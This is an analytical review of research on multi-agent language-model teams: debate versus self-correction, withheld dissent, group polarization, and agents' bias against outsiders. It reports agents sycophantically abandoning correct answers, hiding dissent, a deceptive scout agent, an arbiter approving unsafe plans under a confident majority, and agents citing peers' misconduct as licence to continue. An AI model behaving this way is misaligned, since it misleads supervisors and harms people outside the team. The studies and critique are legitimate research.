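Yao and colleagues then used instructions to make each debater more or less agreeable. Their eight-point scale ran from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. Two copies of Qwen were least accurate, at 81.98%, when both were peacemakers. The best combination of settings reached 83.87%, while one Qwen model working alone scored 85.50%. Reducing agreeableness therefore helped somewhat, but not enough for two debaters to match a single model. In another version, where a judge read the debate and picked the answer, making the judge more agreeable hardly changed accuracy.

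Yao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 between an agent's sycophancy and how often it abandoned right answers. They told another model to rate sycophancy by looking for agents that changed their answers to match others without independent reasoning. That is close to the behaviour the rating was supposed to explain, so the correlation is less impressive than it sounds.

To tell whether teammates help, researchers also need to know what the agents would have achieved by rethinking alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies of a small model. Each copy answered a question and revised its answer twice. In debates, it first read the other nine copies' answers, reasoning and stated confidence. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third version, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The most common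 final answer became the team's answer, and the teams were right this often:

| Model | Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | College subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | College subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
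| Llama 3.1 8B | College subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used less than half as much text as debate. A single Qwen model answering once got only 25.6% of the arithmetic problems right, so debate would have looked very successful without the self-correction teams for comparison.

Debate made most of the teams more unanimous. On arithmetic, 83.5% of Qwen copies ended on their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Debate also apparently eliminated some right minority answers. In a further test with a larger Qwen model, at least one copy still had the right answer at the end of 59.9% of debates, compared with 70.0% for self-correction.

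Ministral's collapse on arithmetic had a different cause. Its copies agreed less after debate, so reading the others' work seems to have confused them. On the college questions, Qwen copies gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call sycophancy. The figure is weak evidence of conformity, because 87.2% of the copies already gave their team's most common answer before they had read anyone else's.

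Average confidence changed by less than two points, mainly because it had little room to rise. Ministral's copies averaged 98.1% confidence after debating arithmetic, compared with 97.9% after self-correction, even though only 14.4% of their answers after debate were right. However, debate made each agent's confidence even less useful to a supervisor trying to tell right answers from wrong ones. On college questions, Qwen's copies were 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones after self-correction, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate.

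### Comparing people and models

Human groups lose right answers too. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with several thousand chats among groups of three open-weight models. In both, the players had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each player answered alone, then discussed the puzzle with the group and could change their answer.

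Discussion raised the average human score from 0.59 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The model groups' average score rose by 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the models. But 48% of the human groups finished below their best member's starting score, compared with 22% to 41% of the model groups.

Human and model groups reached their answers differently, though. The models followed the majority more and settled earlier than people did. When only one member had picked a particular card, human groups almost always brought it up, while model groups often didn't. Agents with wrong answers also asked more urgently to speak than agents with right ones. Before discussion, the probability that a model assigned to its answer was a moderately good guide to whether the answer was right, but not once discussion began.

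Even when all three models started with the right answer, their average score fell by about 0.11 after they talked. These groups had no dissent to silence, so talking can also do harm in other ways.

Tak and colleagues chose models for which the puzzle is difficult. A group of GPT-5 agents scored 0.983, which left discussion almost no room to improve or worsen the result. Discussion may also make little difference on many simple questions that stronger models now face, but it is more likely to matter for judgments about what a stranger wants.

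### Facts that only one member knows

Losing a fact can be worse than losing an answer, because sometimes no agent has the right answer until the group combines its facts. Suppose four agents all know two reasons to email the food bank: it relies on volunteers, and the program is free. Each agent also knows a different reason not to. The website asks suppliers not to write, the food bank has just bought similar software, the coordinator is on leave, and the program can't handle night shifts. Each agent sees two reasons for and one against, while the group as a whole has two for and four against. But if the agents discuss only what they all know, they will all agree to send the email.

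Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when a group can recognize the best option only by pooling what its members know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the original experiment. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, students read about candidates for student president and then met in groups to choose the best one. The groups often failed because members mostly discussed information that everyone already had and that supported their existing preferences.

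How much group members share may depend on the kind of question they face. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which students discussed a murder mystery, to test whether groups overlook fewer unshared clues when they believe the evidence is sufficient to identify the culprit. If they do, agents should share less when nobody expects a provable answer, which is usually the case when a team is deciding whether to write to a stranger.

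Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test of Claude models, published in August. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property. The facts all four had favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were split among them. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36% of trials, less often than if they had chosen at random. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups failed because of how they shared and used the facts, not because the models couldn't reason from them.

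### When dissent stays unspoken

A fact that only one agent knows can be lost if that agent never speaks up, or if it does and nobody changes their mind. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities with a mathematical model of a team choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

The model's two main quantities are single-agent accuracy and the withholding rate. Single-agent accuracy, *p*, is the chance that an agent is right before any discussion. If *p* is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Discussion can do better than this if agents with the right answer persuade the others.

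The withholding rate, *c*, is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. An agent that does so then comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. If it states its own answer instead, the disagreement may make agents reconsider. They then move towards the right answer at a net rate of *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), where *ρ* measures how readily they reconsider and *r* is the chance that they settle on the right answer when they do.

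If almost everyone starts out wrong, the few agents with the right answer gain ground only if open dissent corrects others faster than silence converts the dissenters:

(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*

This is true when the withholding rate is below a critical value:

*c** = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*)

Suppose *ρ* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5. Then *γ* = 0.6, and the critical rate is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If dissenters hide their view 40% of the time, the correction rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the conversion rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the right answer spreads and the team can overturn a wrong majority. If they hide it 70% of the time, the rates are 0.18 and 0.35, and the right answer dies out.

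Above the critical rate, the outcome depends on *p*. The team still ends up right if enough agents start out right, but it stays wrong if most start out wrong. If *a* is zero, the critical rate is 1, so silence alone never keeps the team wrong permanently. That happens only when agents come to believe an answer they first stated just to fit in.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models, mostly in teams of five choosing whom to hire. In each of three rounds, an agent announced its choice and could reveal one private clue. The researchers also asked each agent for its private choice, which the others never saw. They told some teams that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". They told agents in other teams that the team valued agreement and would evaluate them partly on cohesion. The cohesion instruction made agents withhold more, and the teams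 that went further above their critical rate gained less from discussion. This pattern also appeared on two of three other sets of problems and was unclear on the third.

To test whether silence caused the losses, the researchers replaced agents' public answers in four of the models. Making every agent repeat the visible majority answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Publishing every agent's private answer helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models, all newer, already gave the same answers in public as in private, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

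Models that reason at length before answering hid less, but their private answers moved to the majority's side more readily. They also tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold clues against it. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested.

Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as "withholding" whenever it privately disagreed with the majority in one round and publicly joined it in the next, even if new evidence had persuaded it. The term therefore makes the behaviour sound more cowardly than it was. For the reasoning models, the evidence that had been shared usually favoured the majority in these cases, and the agents' private answers had usually changed too, so they may have been responding sensibly to one-sided evidence. Telling them to be brave would not help much, because they lacked the clues that their teammates had kept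 back.

Agents also withheld less when a private clue was strong enough to rule out an option. By that pattern, an agent that has read "please do not email us" on the food bank's website is more likely to speak up than one that only suspects the coordinator is busy.

### More trust or more doubt

Telling agents to take lone dissenters more seriously is a risky remedy, as Anthropic's second test shows. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent that any of them might. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

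Anthropic warns that no single adjustment can fix both problems. Making an agent more sceptical of every teammate makes it harder to fool, but also more likely to dismiss the one teammate who knows the decisive fact. Making it more open to everyone has the opposite effect.

This trade-off applies to agents that become generally more or less trusting. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve at telling good reports from bad ones. Anthropic compares this to courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. For an agent team, this would mean asking how a teammate could know something rather than how many teammates believe it.

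Following the majority is often harmless and sometimes useful. If agents only need to choose the same file format, the most popular one will do. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in a 2026 study in *Science Advances* that Mansuri and colleagues cite, report that AI agents can coordinate by following the majority in groups beyond human scale. But a group's success in agreeing on a convention is not evidence that it will agree on the truth. Following the majority can also make misconduct seem acceptable. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a real 2026 incident in which agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue, although they may already have been inclined to misbehave.

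### What praise might add

In all these experiments on models, the agents passed on answers, reasons, clues or levels of confidence, and researchers did not add or remove compliments. Yao and colleagues' peacemakers and Mansuri and colleagues' cohesion instruction come closest to testing the claim about mutual affirmation, because both made harmony a goal. But an agent that expects to lose marks for disagreeing has a reason to keep quiet that a compliment alone doesn't provide.

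The messages in Mansuri and colleagues' experiment contain only a choice and at most one clue, so researchers could easily add a line of praise and leave everything else the same. If praise silences doubt, the withholding rate *c* should rise. If it makes agents readier to believe the majority, *a* should rise instead, which lowers the critical rate. In the worked example, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the critical rate from 0.55 to 0.40. A team that hid 45% of its dissent could correct a wrong majority at the lower value of *a* but not at the higher one.

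Compliments for raising problems might instead lower *c*, so a test should compare praise for a teammate's plan with praise for a teammate's objection.

### When discussion improves answers

Discussion helps most when members bring different information or different first answers. In Tak and colleagues' puzzle, when no model in a group started with the right answer, the group gained 0.10 on average if all three models gave the same wrong answer and 0.18 if they gave three different ones. Mixing different models helped only because it produced more varied first answers. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem with a hidden profile. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever solved it, while initial disagreement made success more likely.

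Adding a third debater can also help. On a broad set of exam questions, two Qwen models and a Llama model scored 73.0% after debating, compared with 66.5% for the better model alone. Yao and colleagues did not compare this with a simple vote among the three models' first answers, so some of the gain may have come from combining three answers rather than from the debate.

Discussion is also safer when agents can check one another's claims against something outside the conversation. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, mostly because the team processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups had to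 search, they found flaws at about the same rate per unit of text processed, so discussion gave no clear advantage there but did no obvious harm.

Minson et al. found that pairs made more accurate estimates when they discussed them than when they only exchanged numbers. People gave more weight to their partner's view, and became more accurate, when they asked what the partner's estimate was based on than when they explained their own. An agent on the food bank team could ask its two teammates why they put the chance of a welcome at 70%. If both name the web page that it has also read, their agreement is no reason to raise its own estimate.

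## Whether discussion pushes a group to extremes

Agreement may change what a team is willing to do as well as how sure it is. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually lean further that way afterward, an effect called group polarization. Just hearing others confirm an opinion can make it more extreme, which is the finding about people that most resembles mutual affirmation among agents. Language models have not clearly shown the same shift. In the most direct test, groups of agents ended with about the same positions they started with.

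### From risky choices to racial attitudes

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found that people accepted worse odds after discussing risky choices in a group. He asked them to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a better reward. In one problem, an engineer with a secure job receives an offer from a new company that might fail. Participants gave the lowest chance of the company's success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, at which he should accept. Psychologists had assumed that a group would settle on the average of its members' opinions, as the essay *Meta-analysis* recounts.

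Stoner asked what odds of success were acceptable, not how likely success was. In the food bank example, those odds correspond to the 0.8 threshold for sending the email. A team whose discussion lowered its threshold to 0.6 would be acting as if the harm from an unwelcome email were only 1.5 instead of 4.

Later experiments, summarized in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), showed that the shift was not always towards risk. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion strengthened French students' liking for President de Gaulle and their dislike of Americans. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop had people discuss race with others who held similar racial attitudes, and the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups widened. Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that groups move further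 in whichever direction they already lean. More than 200 studies have since found this pattern in groups whose members lean the same way.

Some of these attitudes concerned people outside the group. But if discussion strengthens whatever view a group already holds, it should make a considerate group more considerate. The claim about AI agents therefore also depends on the team leaning towards bothering people in the first place.

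Groups can polarize without meeting face to face, which matters for agents that communicate by text. In 2002, Sia and colleagues found that polarization could be stronger in online discussions where people could not see or identify one another. They attributed this partly to people raising more new arguments.

### Measuring a shift

Suppose that four agents rate the plan to email the food bank from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), before and after a discussion. These invented ratings show three possible results:

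| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Average | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | |
| After: convergence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After: polarization | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| After: moderation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The shift is the average after discussion minus the average before. The sign is reversed for a group that starts out against the plan, so a positive shift always means the group moved further in its original direction. The agents end up closer together in all three cases, but the group becomes more extreme only in the second.

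In politics, "polarization" often means that people split into opposing camps. *Knowledge through social networks* points out that this meaning often conflicts with the one used here, because a group that moves together towards an extreme may be losing its internal differences.

Rating scales with only a few fixed categories can also exaggerate the apparent move towards extremes, as the simulations in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* showed. Brauer and colleagues used a finer, 29-point scale for their final ratings and found a reliable but modest difference in extremity between issues that groups had discussed and issues they had not. On a measure of extremity from 0 to 14, discussed issues averaged 5.81 and undiscussed ones 4.84, after adjusting for the students' initial opinions.

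### New arguments and social comparison

One explanation is that members learn new arguments. Suppose there are six equally good reasons to send the email and three not to. Each of three agents knows two of the reasons for it and one of the reasons against, with no overlap, so each starts with a balance of one in favour. If they share everything, the balance rises to three, and a stronger preference is justified. If they share only the reasons in favour, each agent knows all six of those but only its own reason against. The balance is then five, which is two too high because each agent hasn't heard the other two reasons against.

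The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as slightly above average in whatever their group values. When they discover that others share their view more than they had thought, they move a little further to stay ahead, and if everyone does this, the group's average moves too.

Each explanation has experimental support. People shift after reading new arguments, even when they don't know what anyone else thinks, and also after seeing only other people's positions. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that arguments are enough to cause the shift. It was a reply to Sanders and Baron, who held that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis of many experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes operate and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

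Evenly divided groups are a useful test because the two sides should move apart if social comparison drives the change in opinion, and closer together if the exchange of arguments does. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students in which the sides moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also appeared but was small by comparison.

If groups polarize because their members hear new arguments, copies of one model that have read the same web page should polarize little unless they mistake repeated arguments for new ones. Social comparison could still affect them if models have learned to compare themselves with others. The Village agents' running totals of kind acts would have made such comparisons easy.

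In 1990, Hogg, Turner and Davidson proposed a third account, in which members move towards a position that sets their group apart from others. Their experiment supported the prediction that a group becomes riskier when it faces a cautious rival group and more cautious when it faces a risky one. On this account, an agent team that thought of human critics as timid might become bolder.

### Hearing others agree

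In most polarization experiments, people hear arguments as well as agreement. Baron and colleagues studied agreement more directly in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996). College women gave more extreme ratings of attraction after others agreed with them, and less extreme ratings after others disagreed. Dental patients gave more extreme ratings of the comfort of the dentist's chair when fellow patients or the dentist agreed with them. In a third study, people donated more to charity and were more confident in their opinions after others agreed with them.

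The donations show that corroboration can make people act more generously. An agent that already wants to perform acts of kindness might likewise send more emails when its teammates agree with it, because their agreement strengthens that preference. It would not need any ill will towards the recipients.

Baron and colleagues thought that corroboration works by raising confidence, but their fourth study gave this idea only mixed support. Corroboration and contradiction affected confidence more when participants had seen the thing they were rating only briefly. This was expected, because people should rely more on others when they have little information. However, the effect on the ratings themselves was about the same after short and long exposures. If confidence fully explained that effect, it should also have been larger after short exposures. A statistical analysis nevertheless supported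 confidence as the link between corroboration and the ratings.

People also become more extreme by repeating their own views. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs and took turns speaking for 30 seconds, on a schedule that varied how often each student stated and heard opinions on each issue. Each extra time students stated their own view, it became more extreme by an average of 0.09 points, or about half a point over six statements. Hearing more statements had no reliable effect. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

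The effect of repetition was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. The correlation was 0.62 across 16 groups, but Brauer and colleagues had chosen those groups because they showed especially large or small effects of repetition, which tends to inflate a correlation. They therefore ran a second experiment in which they told some groups to use one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Repetition again had more effect in the groups that reused arguments. They concluded that repetition has the most effect when "group members repeat and validate each other's ideas".

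This describes an agent team quite well, because agents restate their plans in status messages and their teammates often repeat the reasons back to them. But the students heard endorsements of their arguments, not compliments.

### Tests with groups of models

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment for agents. They assigned four agents opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them discuss a question until they agreed. Each agent then gave its own rating. The researchers ran 24 versions of this baseline, using three models and various wordings of the instructions.

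The average shift was −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.33 to +0.15, so a small polarizing effect is possible but one of half a point is unlikely. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average fell between 1 and 2, so the agents seem mostly to have compromised.

Liu and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's profile to see whether it would change the result:

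| Tendency described in the sentence | Change in shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 2.5 |
| Reluctant to hold the group up | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| More easily persuaded by new arguments | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Prefers honesty to compromise | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Sees the question as one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Cares about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Only the first sentence had an effect clearly different from zero, and it made groups less extreme. This fits poorly with the claim about mutual affirmation, since praise might encourage a wish not to obstruct the group. The last sentence, which told agents that they cared, had no detectable effect, although EBSCO's *Group Polarization* reports that Moscovici and Zavalloni considered polarization likely when a topic involves people personally. Telling an agent that it cares may not make it behave like a person who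 does.

The results were much more alarming in a second experiment, *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which five agents debated questions such as whether to bring back an outdated encryption protocol. They used web passages that contained safe advice, unsafe advice and ways to reduce the risk. A separate model, the arbiter, read the debate and decided. With DeepSeek's chat model, the arbiter never chose the unsafe option after a neutral debate, but it did so in all 100 cases when three of the five agents argued for it. It ignored ways to reduce the risk in 5% of the neutral cases and 98% of the cases with an unsafe majority.

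However, Mao and colleagues created that majority before the discussion began, by giving the three agents the unsafe passages and telling them to argue for the unsafe option. The result shows that the arbiter gave in to a majority, but not that any agent became more extreme.

The experiment's results on confidence are more relevant. In another pair of conditions, two agents argued for the unsafe option while the other three supplied safe advice or mitigations. The arbiter chose the unsafe option in 6% of cases when everyone used measured language, and in every case when the two agents sounded certain and the other three hedged. If praise makes agents write more confidently, it could lead a supervisor to approve a bad plan without changing the agents' opinions of it.

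Mao and colleagues also argue that longer debates make the problem worse. Their figures for the unsafe majority need careful reading, because many of the arbiter's later answers were not in the required format, so a program could not read them. The fourth column below shows the unsafe share recalculated without those answers.

| Rounds of debate | Unsafe choices | Unreadable answers | Unsafe share of readable answers | Mitigations ignored |
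|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0% | 91% | 72% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 23% | 76% | 96% | 95% |

The apparent improvement in the third round disappears once the unreadable answers are removed, as Mao and colleagues recognize. But unreadable answers also affect their evidence that debate became more harmful. The rate of ignored mitigations rose from 82% to 95%, but only 24% of the third-round answers were readable, so at least 71 of the 95 percentage points must come from unreadable ones. The scoring apparently treated an unreadable answer as ignoring the mitigation, which could account for the whole rise.

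Longer debate seems to have helped when a single unsafe agent had a senior job title. The unsafe share of readable answers fell from 54% after one round to about 38% after three. Mao and colleagues attribute the unreadable answers to conflict among the agents. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where debates apparently of the same length produced no unreadable answers and always ended in an unsafe choice.

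In a third experiment, agents mostly kept the opinions they started with. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, 2026) had GPT-4o agents play foreign-policy advisers, each with a personality based on a real survey respondent. In one discussion, five advisers chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Four preferred the certain option and one preferred the gamble. After seven rounds of argument, each adviser gave the same answer as at the start.

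Another group discussed whether a foreign power had deliberately sunk a ship, killing everyone aboard. All five advisers stressed the uncertainty from the start and spent the discussion proposing ways to gather intelligence. Most ended by calling hostile intent unlikely or somewhat unlikely. These are selected transcripts. Zhu and colleagues also collected private ratings only after the discussion, so there is no way to calculate how much the advisers' opinions shifted. The instructions told agents to stay in character, which gave them good reason not to change their minds.

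### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Mao and colleagues recorded an arbiter's decision, and Zhu and colleagues recorded final opinions. Only Liu and colleagues tested polarization directly, by measuring how far the agents' opinions moved, and they found none.

That test may have been too artificial to detect polarization. People polarize around opinions they already hold and have reasons for. An agent told that its opinion is +3 may have no arguments for that opinion and little reason to defend it. The discussions were also very short, averaging 2.5 speaking turns among four agents, so at least one agent usually said nothing. Repetition had little chance to have an effect, whereas Brauer's groups exchanged 60 statements. Longer contact may matter for models too. Zhu and colleagues cite simulations by Piao and colleagues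 (2026) in which agents formed ties with others who shared their political views, and opinions polarized as the exchanges continued.

The task also affects how much a group disagrees, even when the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of final answers within each group, where zero means unanimity. On the choice about saving lives, groups of equal advisers averaged 0.203, about the same as a group of five split four to one, while matched human groups averaged 0.130. On the question about hostile intent, the agents averaged 0.021 and the people 0.037. The choice about saving lives was a gamble with stated odds that more information could not change, so advisers with different attitudes to risk had no obvious way to agree. On the question about hostile intent, the advisers were explicitly told that they lacked further information, which gave them all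 the same reason to be cautious.

Training could have a similar effect by giving agents a shared lean towards caution. Zhu and colleagues note that GPT-4o is among the more restrained models on a foreign-policy test. If discussion strengthens such a lean, it should make these agents more careful about accusing another country of an attack. That caution may not extend to a thank-you email, which hardly looks dangerous. In the Village, the kindness goal gave every agent a reason to lean towards sending. If the findings on human groups also apply to models, agreement would make such a team more eager to send, though no experiment has yet shown this.

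Researchers could test this in AI agents with a version of Stoner's question. They would privately ask each agent how likely a stranger must be to welcome an email before the agent would send it, and separately how likely it thinks a welcome is. The agent would then exchange many short messages with scripted teammates who endorsed its view, praised the agent without taking a position, or did neither. If agents respond to agreement as people do, endorsement should lower the threshold for sending among agents that began eager to send and raise it among those that began reluctant. If praise makes agents bolder, it should lower the threshold for both groups.

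## How agents judge people and agents outside the team

A team that is too sure of its plan harms a stranger only if it also misjudges or ignores her. It can rate her lower than it would rate a teammate, discount what she says because she is an outsider, or forget about her. In experiments, language models rated outsiders lower and discounted what they said when given only a group label, so neither behavior requires teammates to praise each other. Forgetting fits the Village emails best, but the evidence about it is less direct.

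Each failure can lead to one of the three errors in the food bank example. A team that rated the coordinator lower would give too little weight to her time. One that discounted her views could overestimate how much she would welcome an email, even after reading "please do not email us" on her website. A team that forgot about her would have no reason to look at the website.

### Dividing points between two groups

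In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) adapted his experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 1 was best for the first student, column 13 was best for the second, and column 7 treated them equally. The agent received none of the points.

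When both students came from the same group, the agents chose a column close to 7 on average. When the first student was an insider and the second an outsider, their choices shifted in the insider's favour. The table shows the average column for three costs of favouritism.

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Two insiders | Insider and outsider, both agents | Insider and an outsider described as human |
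|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When each extra point for the insider took one point from the outsider, column 4 gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9, while column 7 gave each 12. At the lowest rate of exchange, one agent gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, explaining, "I want to support my own group member the most". The same agent treated two outsiders equally and called that fair.

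At the lowest cost, favouritism also raised the total, from −4 points in column 7 to +5 in column 1. An agent that cared about the total so had a reason to choose an extreme column, and the label only had to determine which one. A concern for the total can't explain the result at the highest cost, where column 1 lowered the total from 0 to −9 and the agents still tended to favour their own group.

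The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. They think models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a person. When they undermined that belief, the bias returned, and at the two lower costs it became stronger than it had been between groups of agents. A filter that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' profiles and memories removed the bias again.

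The bias between groups of agents grew over the trials, possibly because each agent wrote reflections on its choices and read them later. With a group described as human, the agents' choices became more even-handed over the trials.

This bias is a poor explanation for the Village emails, because the agents there knew that they were writing to people.

### Watching insiders favour one another

Wang's agents could favour their own group without giving anything up, and *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found much weaker favouritism when that was not the case. Chen put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had each divide ten points between an insider and an outsider. When the agent could keep nothing, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models strongly favoured the insider on the label alone, typically by about 6 points. When the agent could keep points for itself, the gap in those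 models shrank to about 2. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

Once giving required a sacrifice, the agents' shared history mattered more than the label. Before the test, the agents had played ten rounds in which they divided points among themselves, and each had a log of who gave what to whom. In 11 of the 15 models, this history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points to the gap. The agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's label.

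Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones. When the logs showed members treating both groups equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When they showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, all 15 models favoured the other side too. Chen concludes that the agents were copying the behaviour they had seen and applying it to strangers. Most models could also disregard group membership. When the insider had been stingy and the outsider generous, 11 models gave more to the outsider, and only the four smallest still favoured the insider.

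Agents that had watched insiders do one another favours treated outsiders worse, which comes close to the claim about mutual affirmation. But the invented logs suggest that this bias came from copying a preference for insiders over outsiders, rather than from kindness within the group. Members who shared equally also gave insiders points, and their example produced almost no bias. If so, a team that is as warm to strangers as to its own members should stay fair to strangers. The Village agents, who thanked one another and then thanked programmers, look more like that kind of team.

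The newest models in the experiment showed almost no favouritism. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after live play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did much the same. These models had shared evenly during play, so their logs contained little favouritism to copy. When Chen gave Astra an invented history in which each side favoured its own, it responded strongly. Such models may therefore be unlikely to start favouring their own side but still able to learn to do so from teammates. Wording also mattered in some small and mid-sized models, where rewriting the instructions as plain prose removed the effect of history.

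### A taste for model-written text

A model may favour text written by other models even when the text isn't labelled as such. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and the other by a model. The paper is an early version of a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The model had to recommend one of the two advertised items, and the instructions did not mention authorship. In a second test, it chose between two abstracts of the same scientific paper. The table shows how often each chooser picked the item that GPT-4 had described.

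| Chooser | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Human readers | 28% | 60% |

Unlike the models, the human readers could say that they had no preference. Without those answers, the human figures are 30% for products and 65% for papers. The gap between humans and models is still very large for products, but it is modest for papers, and GPT-4 may have written better abstracts than the scientists. Laurito and colleagues therefore conclude that the models discriminated against human sellers, but leave the question open for papers. Their readers were a small group of research assistants, not ordinary shoppers.

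GPT-3.5 and Mixtral favored GPT-4's product descriptions at least as strongly as GPT-4 did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the study, also detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. The models seem to prefer similar prose, which is different from being loyal to a team.

This preference could still put outsiders at a disadvantage. A team comparing a colleague's polished case for an email with the coordinator's two-line reply might find the colleague more persuasive because of the prose. The models tested are old, so researchers would need to repeat the test on current ones before relying on the size of the effect.

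### Discounting what outsiders say

An outsider's opinion can lose weight even when it is just a letter on a multiple-choice test. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models nine kinds of task, from comparing lengths of lines to science and logic. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it saw the same question again with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. With no labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. Labels changed the rate as follows:

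| Basis of the groups | Seven insiders wrong | Seven outsiders wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Family of model | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Soffer and colleagues based their study on a 1990 experiment with people, in which the corresponding rates were 32% without groups, 58% for insiders and 8% for outsiders. The models resembled people in discounting outsiders but were much less swayed by insiders.

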